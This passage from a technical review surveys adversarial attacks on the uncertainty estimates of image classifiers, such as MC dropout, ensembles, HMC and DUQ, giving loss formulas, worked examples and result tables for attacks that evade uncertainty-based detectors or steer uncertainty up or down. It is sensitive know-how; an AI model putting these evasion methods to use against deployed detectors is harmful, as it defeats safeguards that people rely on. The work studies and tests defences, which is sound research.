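Feinman and colleagues ran two versions of the basic iterative method, one that stopped as soon as the predicted class changed and one that continued for a fixed number of steps, well beyond that point. On CIFAR-10, the variance rose for 83.4% of the images in the first version but only 4.0% in the second. Their combined detector still caught the images from the second version, because its other measure was abnormal for nearly all of them. A detector that used only the variance would have rated most of these images safer than the originals.

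For example, suppose a classifier has two classes and makes two passes, and the true class leads by s + 1 in the raw scores of one pass and by s − 1 in the other. As the attacker gradually lowers s from 4 to −4, the averaged prediction changes class at s = 0.

| Average lead of the true class, s | Its probability in the two passes | Predictive entropy | Summed variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.993 and 0.953 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
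| 2 | 0.953 and 0.731 | 0.44 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 0.731 and 0.269 | 0.69 | 0.107 |
| −2 | 0.269 and 0.047 | 0.44 | 0.025 |
| −4 | 0.047 and 0.007 | 0.12 | 0.001 |

In every row, the raw scores of the passes differ by the same amount. Near the boundary, this difference determines which class scores higher, so the probabilities differ greatly between passes. Far from the boundary on either side, the softmax gives nearly all the probability to one class in both passes, so the difference in raw scores hardly changes the probabilities. The last row has exactly the same uncertainty as the first, although its prediction is wrong.

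Ledda and colleagues describe the same two phases in attacks on real networks. The variance grows until the prediction flips, then shrinks as the new class overtakes the others. An attacker who keeps the original class never has to cross this peak in variance. The pattern is not universal. When Feinman and colleagues pushed MNIST images well past the boundary, 60.7% still had higher variance than their originals.

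Where an attack stops largely determines whether a dropout detector catches it. An attack designed to find the smallest change that flips the label stops just past the decision boundary, where uncertainty is highest. This probably explains why the detector flagged 75% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's standard attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, since that attack was not designed to evade the detector. The size of the change matters less. In Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, FGSM altered the images more on average than the longer iterative attack did, yet it usually raised the variance.

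Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, measured how well uncertainty estimates detect attacks on CIFAR-10. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the predicted class and passed the uncertainty threshold. MC dropout with mutual information detected FGSM attacks well, but it failed almost completely against two ten-step attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Even a threshold strict enough to reject about 90% of the clean images would have let about 90% of these attacks through. Predictive entropy from a single ordinary network did about equally well, so MC dropout's extra passes brought no visible benefit.

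A defender might also reject images with suspiciously low uncertainty. Malinin and Gales suggest a detector that accepts an image only if its uncertainty lies within a certain distance of a typical value. This would catch attacks that push uncertainty unusually low. But an attacker who knows the rule can stop at an ordinary level of uncertainty. The rule could also reject genuine images, since many of them, such as sharp photographs of typical objects, have very low uncertainty.

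### Attacks built to defeat the detector

Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to fool the classifier and the detector together failed. They treated "adversarial" as an extra class, whose score exceeded all others whenever the variance was above the threshold, and ran their usual attack on the combined system. The detector still caught 60% of the images, because the scale of the loss varied too much. Their attack minimises the size of the change plus a constant times the loss. The variance depends on probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude during the attack, so no constant suited the whole search. Someone who had stopped at this point would have overestimated the detector's robustness.

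Their second attack left the variance out of the loss. They sampled K dropout masks, which gave K fixed networks, chose a wrong target class t and minimised

Σ_j max( max_{i≠t} Z_j(x′)_i − Z_j(x′)_t , −κ ).

Here x′ is the attacked image and Z_j(x′)_i is the raw score that network j gives to class i. The inner difference is negative once t has the highest score. If every sampled network predicts t, a network with a new mask will very probably predict it too, and when all the passes agree, the variance is low. Once t leads by the constant κ in a network, that network contributes no further gradient, so the attack concentrates on the masks for which t does not yet lead by that much. This avoids the waste of averaging logarithmic losses.

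This attack fooled the detector 98% of the time, but it needed larger changes to the images than an attack on an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner measured each change by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On MNIST the average length rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which was close to the level that people notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes remained invisible.

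Carlini and Wagner judged dropout to be the only one of ten detection methods that they had not completely broken. Making an image that fools the network under any dropout mask is about as hard as making one that fools a different network. An attacker did not need the defender's weights, because images made to fool one MNIST network under any mask also fooled another, trained on different data, 90% of the time, and 98% of the time with changes 15% larger.

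The extra cost seems to come from the random masks and not from the demand for low uncertainty as such. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, wrote both goals directly into the problem. Their high-confidence, low-uncertainty attack looks for the shortest change δ for which

confidence(x + δ) > 0.95 and uncertainty(x + δ) ≤ uncertainty(x),

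where the confidence is that of the wrong class. The attacked image therefore has to be at least as certain as the genuine one. Because the uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network changes too erratically for this kind of search, they attacked Gaussian process classifiers, whose uncertainty varies smoothly and which involve no random masks.

The attack succeeded except when the confidence ended at about 0.948. The condition on uncertainty added very little to the average change. The change was 0.030 with the condition and 0.029 without it for telling handwritten threes from eights, and 0.008 and 0.006 for a set of spam e-mails.

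Grosse and colleagues then gave the same inputs to a Bayesian neural network that had not been used to make them. It misclassified many of them, often with high confidence and low uncertainty, and classified some others correctly but with low confidence, which reverses the usual relationship. When the images came from an attack on an ordinary network instead, the Bayesian network was mostly uncertain about the ones it misclassified. So attacks on uncertainty can transfer between quite different models. It is less clear how often they would evade a real detector, because all the tasks had only two classes and Grosse and colleagues compared distributions of uncertainty without setting a threshold.

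Malinin and Gales tried to change the predicted class without changing the uncertainty. They took the network's prediction for the clean image, swapped the probabilities of the two most likely classes, and used the result as the attack's target. For example, a prediction of (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) becomes (0.07, 0.90, 0.03). Entropy does not depend on which class has which probability, so an adversarial image that reaches the target has the same predictive entropy as the clean image.

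The attack worked against a single network in almost every case. MC dropout resisted it better, although Malinin and Gales still concluded that the attack could evade it. Part of the difference may be that the attack fixed the averaged prediction, while the detector used mutual information, which can still vary below the limit set by the entropy. In the example that limit is 0.39, so the passes can still disagree noticeably. An attack on the mutual information itself would have been a harder test.

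When Malinin and Gales transferred these images to networks trained from other random starts, the attack failed and every model could detect it. This result differs from Carlini and Wagner's 90%, but they had optimised their images to work under many masks and had accepted nearly visible changes on an easy data set. Attacks of this kind therefore don't transfer automatically, though black-box attackers could still be harmful.

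### PGD+, an attack in two stages

Feng and colleagues combined the two goals in an attack called PGD+. Its first 40 steps are ordinary PGD against the predicted class. The next 40 start from the resulting image and lower the predictive entropy. Both stages stay within the perturbation budget around the original image. The attacker doesn't need the true label, because the first stage can use the network's prediction for the clean image instead.

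The order matters because lowering the entropy normally strengthens whichever class is already ahead. If the image is still on the correct side of the boundary, this makes the correct prediction more certain. After the first stage, a wrong class is usually ahead, so the same steps make the error more certain. This is a likely reason PGD+ was stronger than an attack on a weighted sum of the two goals, which is penalised for uncertainty while it moves the image across the boundary, where uncertainty peaks. PGD+ was also stronger than 80 steps of PGD against accuracy alone.

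To test detection, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain first and calculated the average selective accuracy. If the network gets every clean image right and every attacked one wrong, a random detector scores 50%. They give 87.5% for a perfect detector and 12.5% for one that rejects all the clean images first, which would be correct if accuracy changed in a straight line as the rejection rate grew. But accuracy is a share of a shrinking number of accepted images, so it follows a curve, and the exact limits are about 84.7% and 15.3%.

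The table gives their results, in per cent, for MC dropout and for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the nearly exact but very slow Bayesian method. FashionMNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing. The "clean" column covers only unattacked images.

| Data and method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 99.4 | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| FashionMNIST, dropout | 99.2 | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
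| MNIST, dropout | 100.0 | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 99.0 | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| MNIST, HMC | 100.0 | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |

On CIFAR-10, PGD+ brought the dropout detector close to the worst possible score, making it reject mostly genuine images and keep the attacked ones. Random noise with a standard deviation equal to the attack's budget had almost no effect (the score was 99.4% on a half-noisy set), so the damage came from the direction of the changes, not their size.

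Plain PGD, which ignores uncertainty, had already caused most of the damage. This fits the earlier results, since 40 steps carry most images well past the boundary. Adding the second stage lowered the score for dropout by only a few more points, and on MNIST the score was slightly higher. The second stage had a larger effect on two other approximate Bayesian methods on MNIST, lowering their scores from 35.3% to 20.3% and from 38.8% to 17.5%.

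For FGSM, the detector's 77.0% is about 17 points better than a random detector would have scored, not the 27 points implied by a 50% baseline. The dropout network still classified 26.5% of the FGSM images correctly, so about 60% of the mixed set was correct before the detector rejected anything, and a random detector would have scored about 60%.

HMC on MNIST is the exception. Its score stayed above 60% under both iterative attacks. Although PGD reduced the network's accuracy on attacked images to 0.6%, its uncertainty still gave some indication of which answers were wrong. Better Bayesian inference may produce uncertainty that is harder to manipulate, as Smith and Gal expected when they blamed dropout's failures on its crude approximation. Alternatively, the attack may have been too weak, since Feng and colleagues had not tuned it for maximum effect on each model. On FashionMNIST the score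 for HMC fell below 50%, so any protection is fragile. The network they tested was also small, with only about 100,000 weights.

Feng and colleagues also used a variant of PGD+ on Smith and Gal's cat-and-dog classifier. Some of the gradients had become too small to be useful during ordinary PGD, so they first attacked the network with dropout switched off. They then turned dropout back on and ran 40 steps to lower the uncertainty. Accuracy fell to 2% and the detector failed completely.

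There is also a theoretical reason to doubt detectors. Feng and colleagues cite Florian Tramèr's 2022 result that a sufficiently reliable detector of adversarial images could be turned into a classifier that resists them, although the conversion would take an impractical amount of computation. Detection is therefore a harder alternative to robust classification than it seems, and claims of success need tests as strict as those for robust classifiers.

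### Reports of dropout as a warning signal in 2025

Researchers in applied fields still present dropout uncertainty as a sign of attack. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) studies lidar, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser pulses, rather than image classification. It reports that a dropout model trained only on genuine data became much more uncertain when the input contained fake points, and proposes using this to detect new attacks. But the fake points in this comparison were spread uniformly over the scene, which made them closer to random noise than to an attack that follows the gradient of the uncertainty.

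Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, trained a network to classify simulated images of grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets. They attacked it with FGSM and PGD, both designed only to change the predicted label, and showed the effect on one grenade image. The uncertainty was 0.222 for the clean image, between 0.278 and 0.555 under FGSM, and 2.454 and 5.614 under PGD at two perturbation budgets. A noisy image that the network classified correctly had an uncertainty of 0.839, so any threshold low enough to flag the FGSM images would have flagged that one too.

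The two studies probably measured different things, which would explain why the sharp rise under PGD seems to contradict the pattern on CIFAR-10. The summed variance of four class probabilities cannot exceed 0.75, so Lekhak and colleagues must have used another quantity, most likely the variance of the raw scores. That variance can grow while the prediction becomes more certain. If a wrong class leads by 20 in one pass and by 26 in another, the raw scores differ widely, yet both passes give the class a probability of practically 1. Measuring the variance of raw scores may therefore detect some attacks that measuring the variance of probabilities would miss. But an attacker can compute the gradient of the raw-score variance just as easily, and Lekhak and colleagues did not test an attack that lowers this variance. They acknowledge that their approach may not work against every type of attack.

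In 2017, Carlini and Wagner asked researchers who propose a detector to attack it with full knowledge of how it works, and to report how many attacks it catches at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The landmine study does neither, so its results apply at most to attackers who don't know anyone is checking the uncertainty.

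## Lowering uncertainty while keeping the predicted class

Sometimes the classifier already predicts a class that suits the attacker. It may have misclassified a blurred photograph, or the photograph may show something that belongs to none of its classes. Only high uncertainty then keeps the system from acting on the prediction, so the attacker can keep the label and just lower the uncertainty. Unlike an attack that changes the label, this one does not have to move the image across a class boundary, where uncertainty peaks.

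Ledda and colleagues designed attacks on MC dropout and deep ensembles for this situation. Each attack runs PGD within the usual perturbation budget. The attacks differ in their loss, the quantity the attacker tries to lower.

### Three losses

The minimum-variance attack lowers the spread directly. For S predictions, it minimises

V = (1/S) Σ_s p_s · p_s − p̄ · p̄,

where p_s · p_s is the sum of the squared class probabilities in prediction s, and p̄ · p̄ is the same sum for the averaged prediction. This is the summed variance in a different notation. It is zero whenever all the predictions are identical, whatever they are.

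The auto-target attack picks the most probable wrong class, w, and minimises

−ln p̄(w).

This attack raises the averaged probability of the wrong class w until the label flips, then keeps raising it until the predictions agree on w. Ledda and colleagues took the idea from Carlini and Wagner's attack on the dropout detector. That earlier attack compared raw scores within each sampled network instead of using the averaged probability.

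The stabilising attack uses the same formula with a different class. It takes k, the class with the highest averaged probability, whether right or wrong, and minimises

−ln p̄(k).

If the classifier gets an image wrong, the most probable wrong class is the predicted one, so w and k are the same and the two attacks are identical. They differ only on images that the classifier gets right.

Cases A, B and C show why the choice of loss matters. Starting from the two contradictory networks of case A, a minimum-variance attack can end at case B, where both predict (0.5, 0.5). It cannot get any further, because the variance is already zero, yet a system that thresholds entropy would still refuse to answer. A stabilising attack heads for case C, where both networks predict (0.95, 0.05) and the entropy is low as well. (Case A is an exact tie, so the attacker would first have to choose one of the two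 classes.)

The stabilising loss depends only on the averaged prediction, not on how much the individual predictions disagree, so it has the same value, 0.693, in A and B. Pushing it low enough still makes the predictions agree, because an average of probabilities can only get close to 1 if nearly all of them are close to 1. The squared probabilities of one prediction add up to at most 1, and if the leading class has an average probability of m, then p̄ · p̄ is at least m². By the formula for V, the variance therefore cannot exceed 1 − m², which is about 0.10 when m is 0.95, 0.02 when m is 0.99 and 0.002 when m is 0.999.

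An attacker can also lower predictive entropy directly, as Feng and colleagues do. With two competing classes, this gives the same PGD steps as the stabilising attack, because entropy falls exactly when the leading class gains probability, and PGD uses only the signs of the gradient. The steps differ at a perfect tie, such as case B, because entropy is at its maximum and has zero gradient, while the stabilising loss still has a gradient once the attacker has picked a class. With more than two classes, the steps can differ because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided.

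### Why agreement alone is a weak target

The gradient of the variance suggests why minimising it directly may be the less efficient method:

∇V = (2/S) Σ_s Σ_c (p_s(c) − p̄(c)) ∇p_s(c).

Each prediction is weighted by its signed distance from the average, and these distances add up to zero. Suppose 29 of 30 dropout passes give a class a probability of 0.9, and one pass gives it 0.1. The average is 0.873. The low prediction is 0.773 below it, and the other 29 are each 0.027 above it, for a total of 0.773. So the attack pushes the low prediction up and the other 29 down, with equal total weight. A change to the image that raised the probability by the same amount in every pass would not affect the variance.

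Dropout passes share most of their weights, so a change to the image that favours a class in one pass will usually favour it in the others too. The stabilising attack benefits from such a change because it adds up the gradients for the leading class, whereas minimising variance subtracts much of this shared effect.

The softmax compresses high probabilities, so raising the leading class's raw score in every pass also brings the passes' predicted probabilities closer together. The minimum-variance attack therefore tends to move images away from the class boundary, and often does much the same as the stabilising attack, though less directly.

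Ledda and colleagues minimised the logarithm of the variance V because it worked better. But taking the logarithm only divides the gradient by V, which is positive, and PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component. In exact arithmetic, the logarithm would therefore not change any step. Any gain must come from numerical precision or some other part of the code.

### The detour through the boundary

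The auto-target attack has to go further than the stabilising attack, as the earlier two-pass example shows. In that example, the true class leads by s + 1 in the raw scores of one pass and by s − 1 in the other. If an image starts at s = 2, the prediction is correct but fairly uncertain. The stabilising attack raises s, and the auto-target attack lowers it.

| Change in s | Stabilising: entropy | Stabilising: variance | Auto-target: entropy | Auto-target: variance |
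|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.025 | 0.44 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.0008 | 0.69 | 0.107 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.00002 | 0.44 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.004 | 0.0000003 | 0.12 | 0.0008 |

The auto-target attack needs a change of 6 to reach the variance that the stabilising attack reaches with a change of 2. Uncertainty rises at first, and after a change of 4 it has only returned to its starting level, although the label is now wrong. Ledda and colleagues say this is why Carlini and Wagner needed unusually large changes. Another likely reason is that those changes had to fool the network under any dropout mask.

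The detour also affects which image the attacker should keep. PGD produces a new image at every step, and an attack on accuracy normally saves the image as soon as the classifier gets it wrong. This rule works badly for an attack on uncertainty. In the example, the label flips just past s = 0, where the variance is more than four times its starting value, so the saved image would look more suspicious than the original.

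Ledda and colleagues found the choice of which image to save crucial. In the auto-target attack, uncertainty first rose and only later fell when they saved misclassified images, but it fell consistently when they always saved the image with the lowest uncertainty so far. If the budget is too small to get past the peak, this second rule can mean keeping the unaltered image. They advise an attacker who cares about uncertainty to prefer a correctly classified clean image to a misclassified one with higher uncertainty.

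With MC dropout, the lowest variance the attacker sees is somewhat too low. Thirty random passes give only a rough estimate of the variance, typically off by about a quarter if the probabilities are normally distributed, so the lowest of 150 such estimates will partly reflect masks that happened to give a low value. A fair test therefore has to measure the saved image again with new masks, preferably more of them, as Ledda and colleagues did.

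### Results on ordinary test images

Ledda and colleagues tested the three attacks on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. For each architecture, they trained three networks with dropout after every convolutional and linear layer, at rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and an ensemble of five ordinary networks. They also took a network trained without dropout and applied random masks only at test time. They call this post hoc dropout, and it appeals to engineers because it works with a network they already have.

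Each attack ran for 150 PGD steps, with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. With a budget of 1/255, each pixel value can change by at most one level out of the 256 in an ordinary image file.

Neither the minimum-variance nor the stabilising attack reduced accuracy, as expected from the example above, since both move images away from the boundary. The stabilising attack lowered variance and predictive entropy more than the other two attacks on both kinds of dropout. The auto-target attack was less effective at small budgets but caught up as the budget grew, except on post hoc dropout, where it had not fully caught up at 8/255.

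Overall, Ledda and colleagues saw no significant difference between post hoc dropout and dropout used in training. However, the minimum-variance attack worked better on post hoc dropout, and the auto-target attack worked better on networks trained with dropout. Post hoc dropout also started with a higher variance, which made it harder to reduce its uncertainty to zero.

The ensemble did worst, perhaps because its five members are fixed, so the attacker can optimise against the exact networks the defender will use. Before the attack, its uncertainty was comparable to that of the networks trained with dropout. At 8/255, every attack reduced its variance to the order of 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁴ for the dropout networks. These figures are for the ResNet-18 with a dropout rate of 0.3.

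For many defenders, the hundredfold difference in variance would not matter. The dropout network's variance of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.01, so its passes differ by about one percentage point. The ensemble's members differ by about a tenth of a percentage point. Carlini and Wagner's version of the dropout detector used a threshold of 0.02, which is 200 times the attacked dropout network's variance, so both systems would pass that test.

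Ledda and colleagues aim for an attack that destroys the link between high uncertainty and error, but these results do not establish that theirs does. They measured average uncertainty and accuracy only on CIFAR-10, and they attacked both correct and incorrect predictions. The CIFAR-10 results show that the attack defeats a fixed uncertainty threshold, but a different test is needed to determine whether it also disrupts the ranking, since the errors may still have the highest uncertainty scores.

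Ledda and colleagues also attacked DUQ, a deterministic method that makes only one prediction per image. DUQ learns a centre for each class in the network's internal features, predicts the class with the nearest centre, and uses the distance to that centre as its uncertainty. An attacker can therefore lower the uncertainty by moving the image's features closer to the nearest centre. Because DUQ has no random masks, the attacker needs only one gradient. Even an attacker who wants to change the label doesn't have to trade that off against low uncertainty, because moving the features towards a wrong class's centre also lowers the uncertainty.

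Their last experiment was on segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image. They added post hoc dropout to a pretrained network and showed results for two images, at a budget of 2/255. The minimum-variance attack reduced the overall variance but was less effective along the edges of objects. They suspect that high uncertainty is unavoidable there because the network has to switch abruptly from one class to another.

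They solved this by pushing every pixel towards a single class, usually the background, which removes the edges. This lowered both variance and entropy across the whole image. Unlike the stabilising attack on a classifier, the attack changes the prediction, because the objects disappear from the map. A similar attack that pushed the pixels towards a wrong label reduced uncertainty much less.

### Images from outside the training classes

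False certainty is most harmful on out-of-distribution images. On familiar images, a system that doesn't use its uncertainty estimate still gets most answers right. When a digit classifier receives a letter, every possible answer is wrong, and the uncertainty estimate is the only safeguard. Keeping the predicted class doesn't limit the attacker here, because there is no correct class to move the prediction away from.

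Ledda and colleagues tested this on a mixture of 600 CIFAR-10 images and 900 CIFAR-100 images. The networks had been trained only on CIFAR-10, so every prediction on a CIFAR-100 image counted as an error. The researchers perturbed only the CIFAR-100 images, then rejected images in order of uncertainty and tracked the accuracy on the rest.

If the network classified all 600 familiar images correctly, accuracy would start at 40%. A perfect ranking would raise it to 100% once the system had rejected the 900 unfamiliar images, while a completely reversed ranking would lower it to zero once the system had rejected the 600 familiar ones.

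Without an attack, all the methods detected the unfamiliar images adequately. Detection got worse as the perturbation budget grew, and eventually the methods rejected the familiar images first. At 8/255, the stabilising attack completely defeated post hoc dropout and the ensemble. The networks trained with dropout were the most robust, especially against the minimum-variance attack. This test does measure ranking, and the attack can reverse that ranking when the attacker perturbs only the images the system should reject.

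In the same test, small budgets quickly damaged DUQ's ranking, but its accuracy did not fall to zero at larger ones. Ledda and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images may lie too far from any class centre for the attack to bring them close. A simpler explanation may be the attack's limited number and size of steps. Against DUQ they used only 10 steps of 0.001, so a pixel could move by at most 0.01, or about 2.6/255. If the step size and the budget use the same pixel scale, the attack could not have used the larger budgets.

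Feng and colleagues ran a similar test with predictive entropy and equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. As in the previous test, the attack targeted only the unfamiliar images, and it required no labels. For CIFAR-10, the unfamiliar images came from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. MNIST and FashionMNIST served as each other's unfamiliar images.

The table gives average selective accuracy in per cent. The "random" column shows what a system would score if it rejected images at random, which is half the network's accuracy on clean images. HMC stands for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

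| Training data and method | Random | No attack | One step (FGSM) | 40 steps (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 47.1 | 77.5 | 75.3 | 15.3 |
| FashionMNIST, dropout | 46.5 | 77.1 | 40.5 | 21.4 |
| MNIST, dropout | 49.7 | 83.9 | 55.2 | 20.0 |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 46.2 | 77.6 | 61.9 | 45.1 |
| MNIST, HMC | 49.6 | 83.9 | 61.0 | 47.2 |

On CIFAR-10, PGD lowered the dropout network's score to 15.3%, close to the lowest possible on an even mix of house numbers and CIFAR-10 images. Nearly every house number must have ended up with lower entropy than nearly every CIFAR-10 image. Two other approximate Bayesian methods fell to 15.3% and 15.2%. This test also had the smallest perturbation budget, 8/255 or about 0.03 of the pixel range, compared with 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 0.3 for MNIST.

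Dropout therefore looks much weaker here than in Ledda and colleagues' mixed test, where it was the most robust method at the same budget. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Feng and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.1, against 0.3 in the results that Ledda and colleagues plotted, so their passes probably resembled each other more. Feng and colleagues also attacked the same measure that decided which images to reject. House numbers are less similar to CIFAR-10 pictures than CIFAR-100 pictures are, which should have made them easier to detect, but this evidently didn't help under attack.

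HMC again withstood the attack better than dropout. Feng and colleagues note that its scores below 50% are worse than random rejection. That is slightly harsh for FashionMNIST, where the network classifies 92.3% of the clean images correctly, so random rejection would score 46.2%. HMC's score of 45.1% is within the reported variation of that figure. The attack seems to have made HMC's uncertainty uninformative on FashionMNIST without reversing it. That is still little help to someone who relies on the warning, but it differs from dropout's failure, which was to give the unfamiliar images lower uncertainty than the familiar ones.

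Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) had already attacked the uncertainty estimates of ensembles on unfamiliar images in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*. They tested plain ensembles and ensembles with adversarial training, a defence in which the networks learn from images perturbed to raise their loss. They paired MNIST with notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, and CIFAR-10 with SVHN. They also attacked methods that compute uncertainty with a Gaussian process or a radial basis function, the formula that DUQ applies to its distances. Feng and colleagues count this study among several that broke the detection of unfamiliar images.

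Lowering the entropy of unfamiliar images may still be harder than raising the uncertainty of familiar ones. Arce and colleagues found this in tests with notMNIST images and ordinary digits.

### One step or many

The number of attack steps made a large difference in Feng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. A single FGSM step lowered dropout's score by about 2 points, while 40 PGD steps with the same budget and target lowered it by 62. Testing with FGSM alone would have made dropout's uncertainty look robust.

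Feng and colleagues describe FGSM as too weak to reverse the ranking, but their results include exceptions. For dropout on FashionMNIST, one FGSM step lowered the score to 40.5%, below the 46.5% of random rejection. For function-space variational inference, a more recent Bayesian method, the score fell to 28.9%. A single step is therefore sometimes enough, and its failure in other cases is weak evidence of robustness.

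### The same weakness in other detectors

Detectors that use neither dropout nor ensembles have the same problem. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked detectors built on large pretrained models, then among the strongest available. Small, targeted changes to the pixels easily made the detectors mistake unfamiliar images for familiar ones, and vice versa. The attack worked on CIFAR-100 versus the closely related CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 versus house numbers, a pair that is much easier to tell apart without an attack.

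Fort attacked scores including the maximum softmax probability and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. A modified version of that distance lost less performance than the other scores, and using an ensemble of several detectors also helped. CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, was also severely vulnerable, even though it needed no training on the classes in question. Better features and more training data evidently improve detection on clean images but don't make the detectors hard to attack.

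More recent comparisons have found similar results. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested ten common scores, none designed to withstand an attack, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without any defence. Under attack, entropy and several other scores computed from a trained network's outputs accepted many unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. The Mahalanobis distance did comparatively well.

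The standard test has changed little since then. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) still uses 40 steps of white-box PGD to raise or lower the detector's own score, as required, over a range of budgets. Feng and colleagues used the same kind of attack on predictive entropy.

### What the attacker has to know

Every attack on dropout and ensembles described here is white-box, but the minimum-variance and stabilising attacks do not need true labels. The attacker can compute the variance from the predictions and get the predicted class by running the image through the network. The auto-target attack strictly requires the true label to identify the most probable wrong class. An attacker who lacks the label can use the second most probable class, which is the same class whenever the prediction is correct.

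*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) points out that, in the tests with unfamiliar images, the attacker must know which images are out-of-distribution. This is often easy, since someone who submits a picture knows what it shows. It is harder for an attacker who has tampered with a camera and perturbs every image it takes. Such an attacker could lower the uncertainty of all the images, which would defeat a fixed uncertainty threshold. The ranking of images by uncertainty might suffer less than in these experiments, because predictions on familiar images would also become more certain.

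It is unclear how well the stabilising attack works without access to the weights. Ledda and colleagues left black-box attacks and the transfer of attacked images between methods to future work, and Feng and colleagues also list transfer as an open question. An attacker could compute the perturbation on a substitute network and use it against the real one. It seems plausible that this would work on familiar images, because two good classifiers usually predict the same class and the attack only has to strengthen that prediction. On unfamiliar images, separately trained networks often predict different classes. A perturbation that strengthens the substitute's prediction could then push the real network towards a class it had ranked second or third, raising its uncertainty instead of lowering it.

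## Raising uncertainty or steering it to a chosen level

Under-confidence attacks, which raise the reported uncertainty, have received less study than over-confidence attacks. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* describes earlier work on them as purely theoretical, with no implemented loss. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) tested attacks that change a model's confidence score but not its predicted label, including an underconfidence attack and a random confidence attack. Methods that use gradient ascent to raise dropout uncertainty have existed since at least 2021, but they were designed to cause wrong labels or produce training images, not to cause false alarms.

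### Equal probabilities or disagreement

An attacker can raise uncertainty by flattening the averaged prediction or by making the single predictions contradict each other. For the first, the attacker minimises the uniform-target loss

−(1/C) Σ_c ln p̄(c),

where C is the number of classes. The loss is lowest when every class has an averaged probability of 1/C, which is also where predictive entropy is highest. For the second, the attacker maximises the summed variance V or the mutual information I, so the loss to minimise is −V or −I.

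In case C, both predictions are (0.95, 0.05) and the uniform-target loss is 1.52. The loss falls to 0.693 in case B, where both predictions are (0.5, 0.5), and also in case A, where they are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). An attacker who starts at C and minimises this loss may therefore stop at B, where predictive entropy is at its maximum but the predictions do not disagree. An attacker who maximises mutual information would prefer A, where it is 0.368, to B, where it is 0. Mutual information is highest, at 0.693, when the two predictions are certain and opposite, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which also gives a variance of 0.5.

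If the defender thresholds mutual information, an image at B passes as safe, so the attack fails. Maximising disagreement works against a threshold on either mutual information or predictive entropy, because predictive entropy is never lower than mutual information. It does not work against a threshold on expected entropy, which is zero when each individual prediction is certain.

Averaging in the wrong order changes the attack here too. If the attacker computes the uniform-target loss for each pass and then averages the losses, instead of averaging the predictions first, the result is lowest only when every pass outputs (0.5, 0.5). The attack therefore removes any disagreement between passes.

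On a real network, flattening the average usually creates some disagreement as a side effect. Suppose the true class leads by 4 in the raw scores of one pass and by 2 in the other. One attack lowers both leads by 3, to 1 and −1. Another lowers only the second lead, by 6 to −4, for the same total change.

| Leads of the true class | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Summed variance |
|---|---|---|---|
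| 4 and 2 (start) | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 1 and −1 (both lowered) | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.107 |
| 4 and −4 (driven apart) | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.465 |

Both attacks end in a tie between the classes, so predictive entropy is the same. Mutual information is about five times higher when the attack pushes the outputs of the passes apart than when it lowers both leads together. It still rises in the second case, because the prediction moves closer to the class boundary.

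With MC dropout, it is probably much easier to shrink the top class's lead over the second class in every pass than to make the passes disagree, because they share most of their weights. The attacker also cannot assign classes to particular passes, since the defender will draw new dropout masks. An ensemble's members are fixed, so an attacker with the weights can push one member towards the first class and another towards the second, and they will still disagree when the defender runs the image.

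The number of predictions also limits disagreement. Mutual information computed from M predictions cannot exceed ln M, which is 1.61 for an ensemble of five, while predictive entropy over ten classes can reach 2.30.

### Steering towards a target

Arce and colleagues treat raising and lowering uncertainty as special cases of moving a Bayesian model's prediction to a target the attacker chooses. Their two attacks need only random draws from the model's distribution over weights, so dropout masks or ensemble members can replace exact Bayesian samples.

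Their point attack moves an expected value. The attacker chooses a function g of the image and the label, and a target G* for its average μ(x′) under the model's predictions, and then minimises

‖μ(x′) − G*‖².

In a regression problem, g could map a wine's quality to its price. For a classifier, Arce and colleagues let g turn the label into a list with a 1 for that class and a 0 for every other class. The average of these lists is the averaged prediction p̄, and setting its target to 1/C for each of the C classes raises predictive entropy.

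The gradient is 2(μ(x′) − G*)ᵀ∇μ(x′), a product of two averages that the attacker has to estimate by sampling. Using the same samples for both would correlate their errors and bias the product, so the attack estimates μ from one batch of samples and ∇μ from an independent batch.

Their distribution attack pulls the whole predictive distribution towards a target distribution π_A. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

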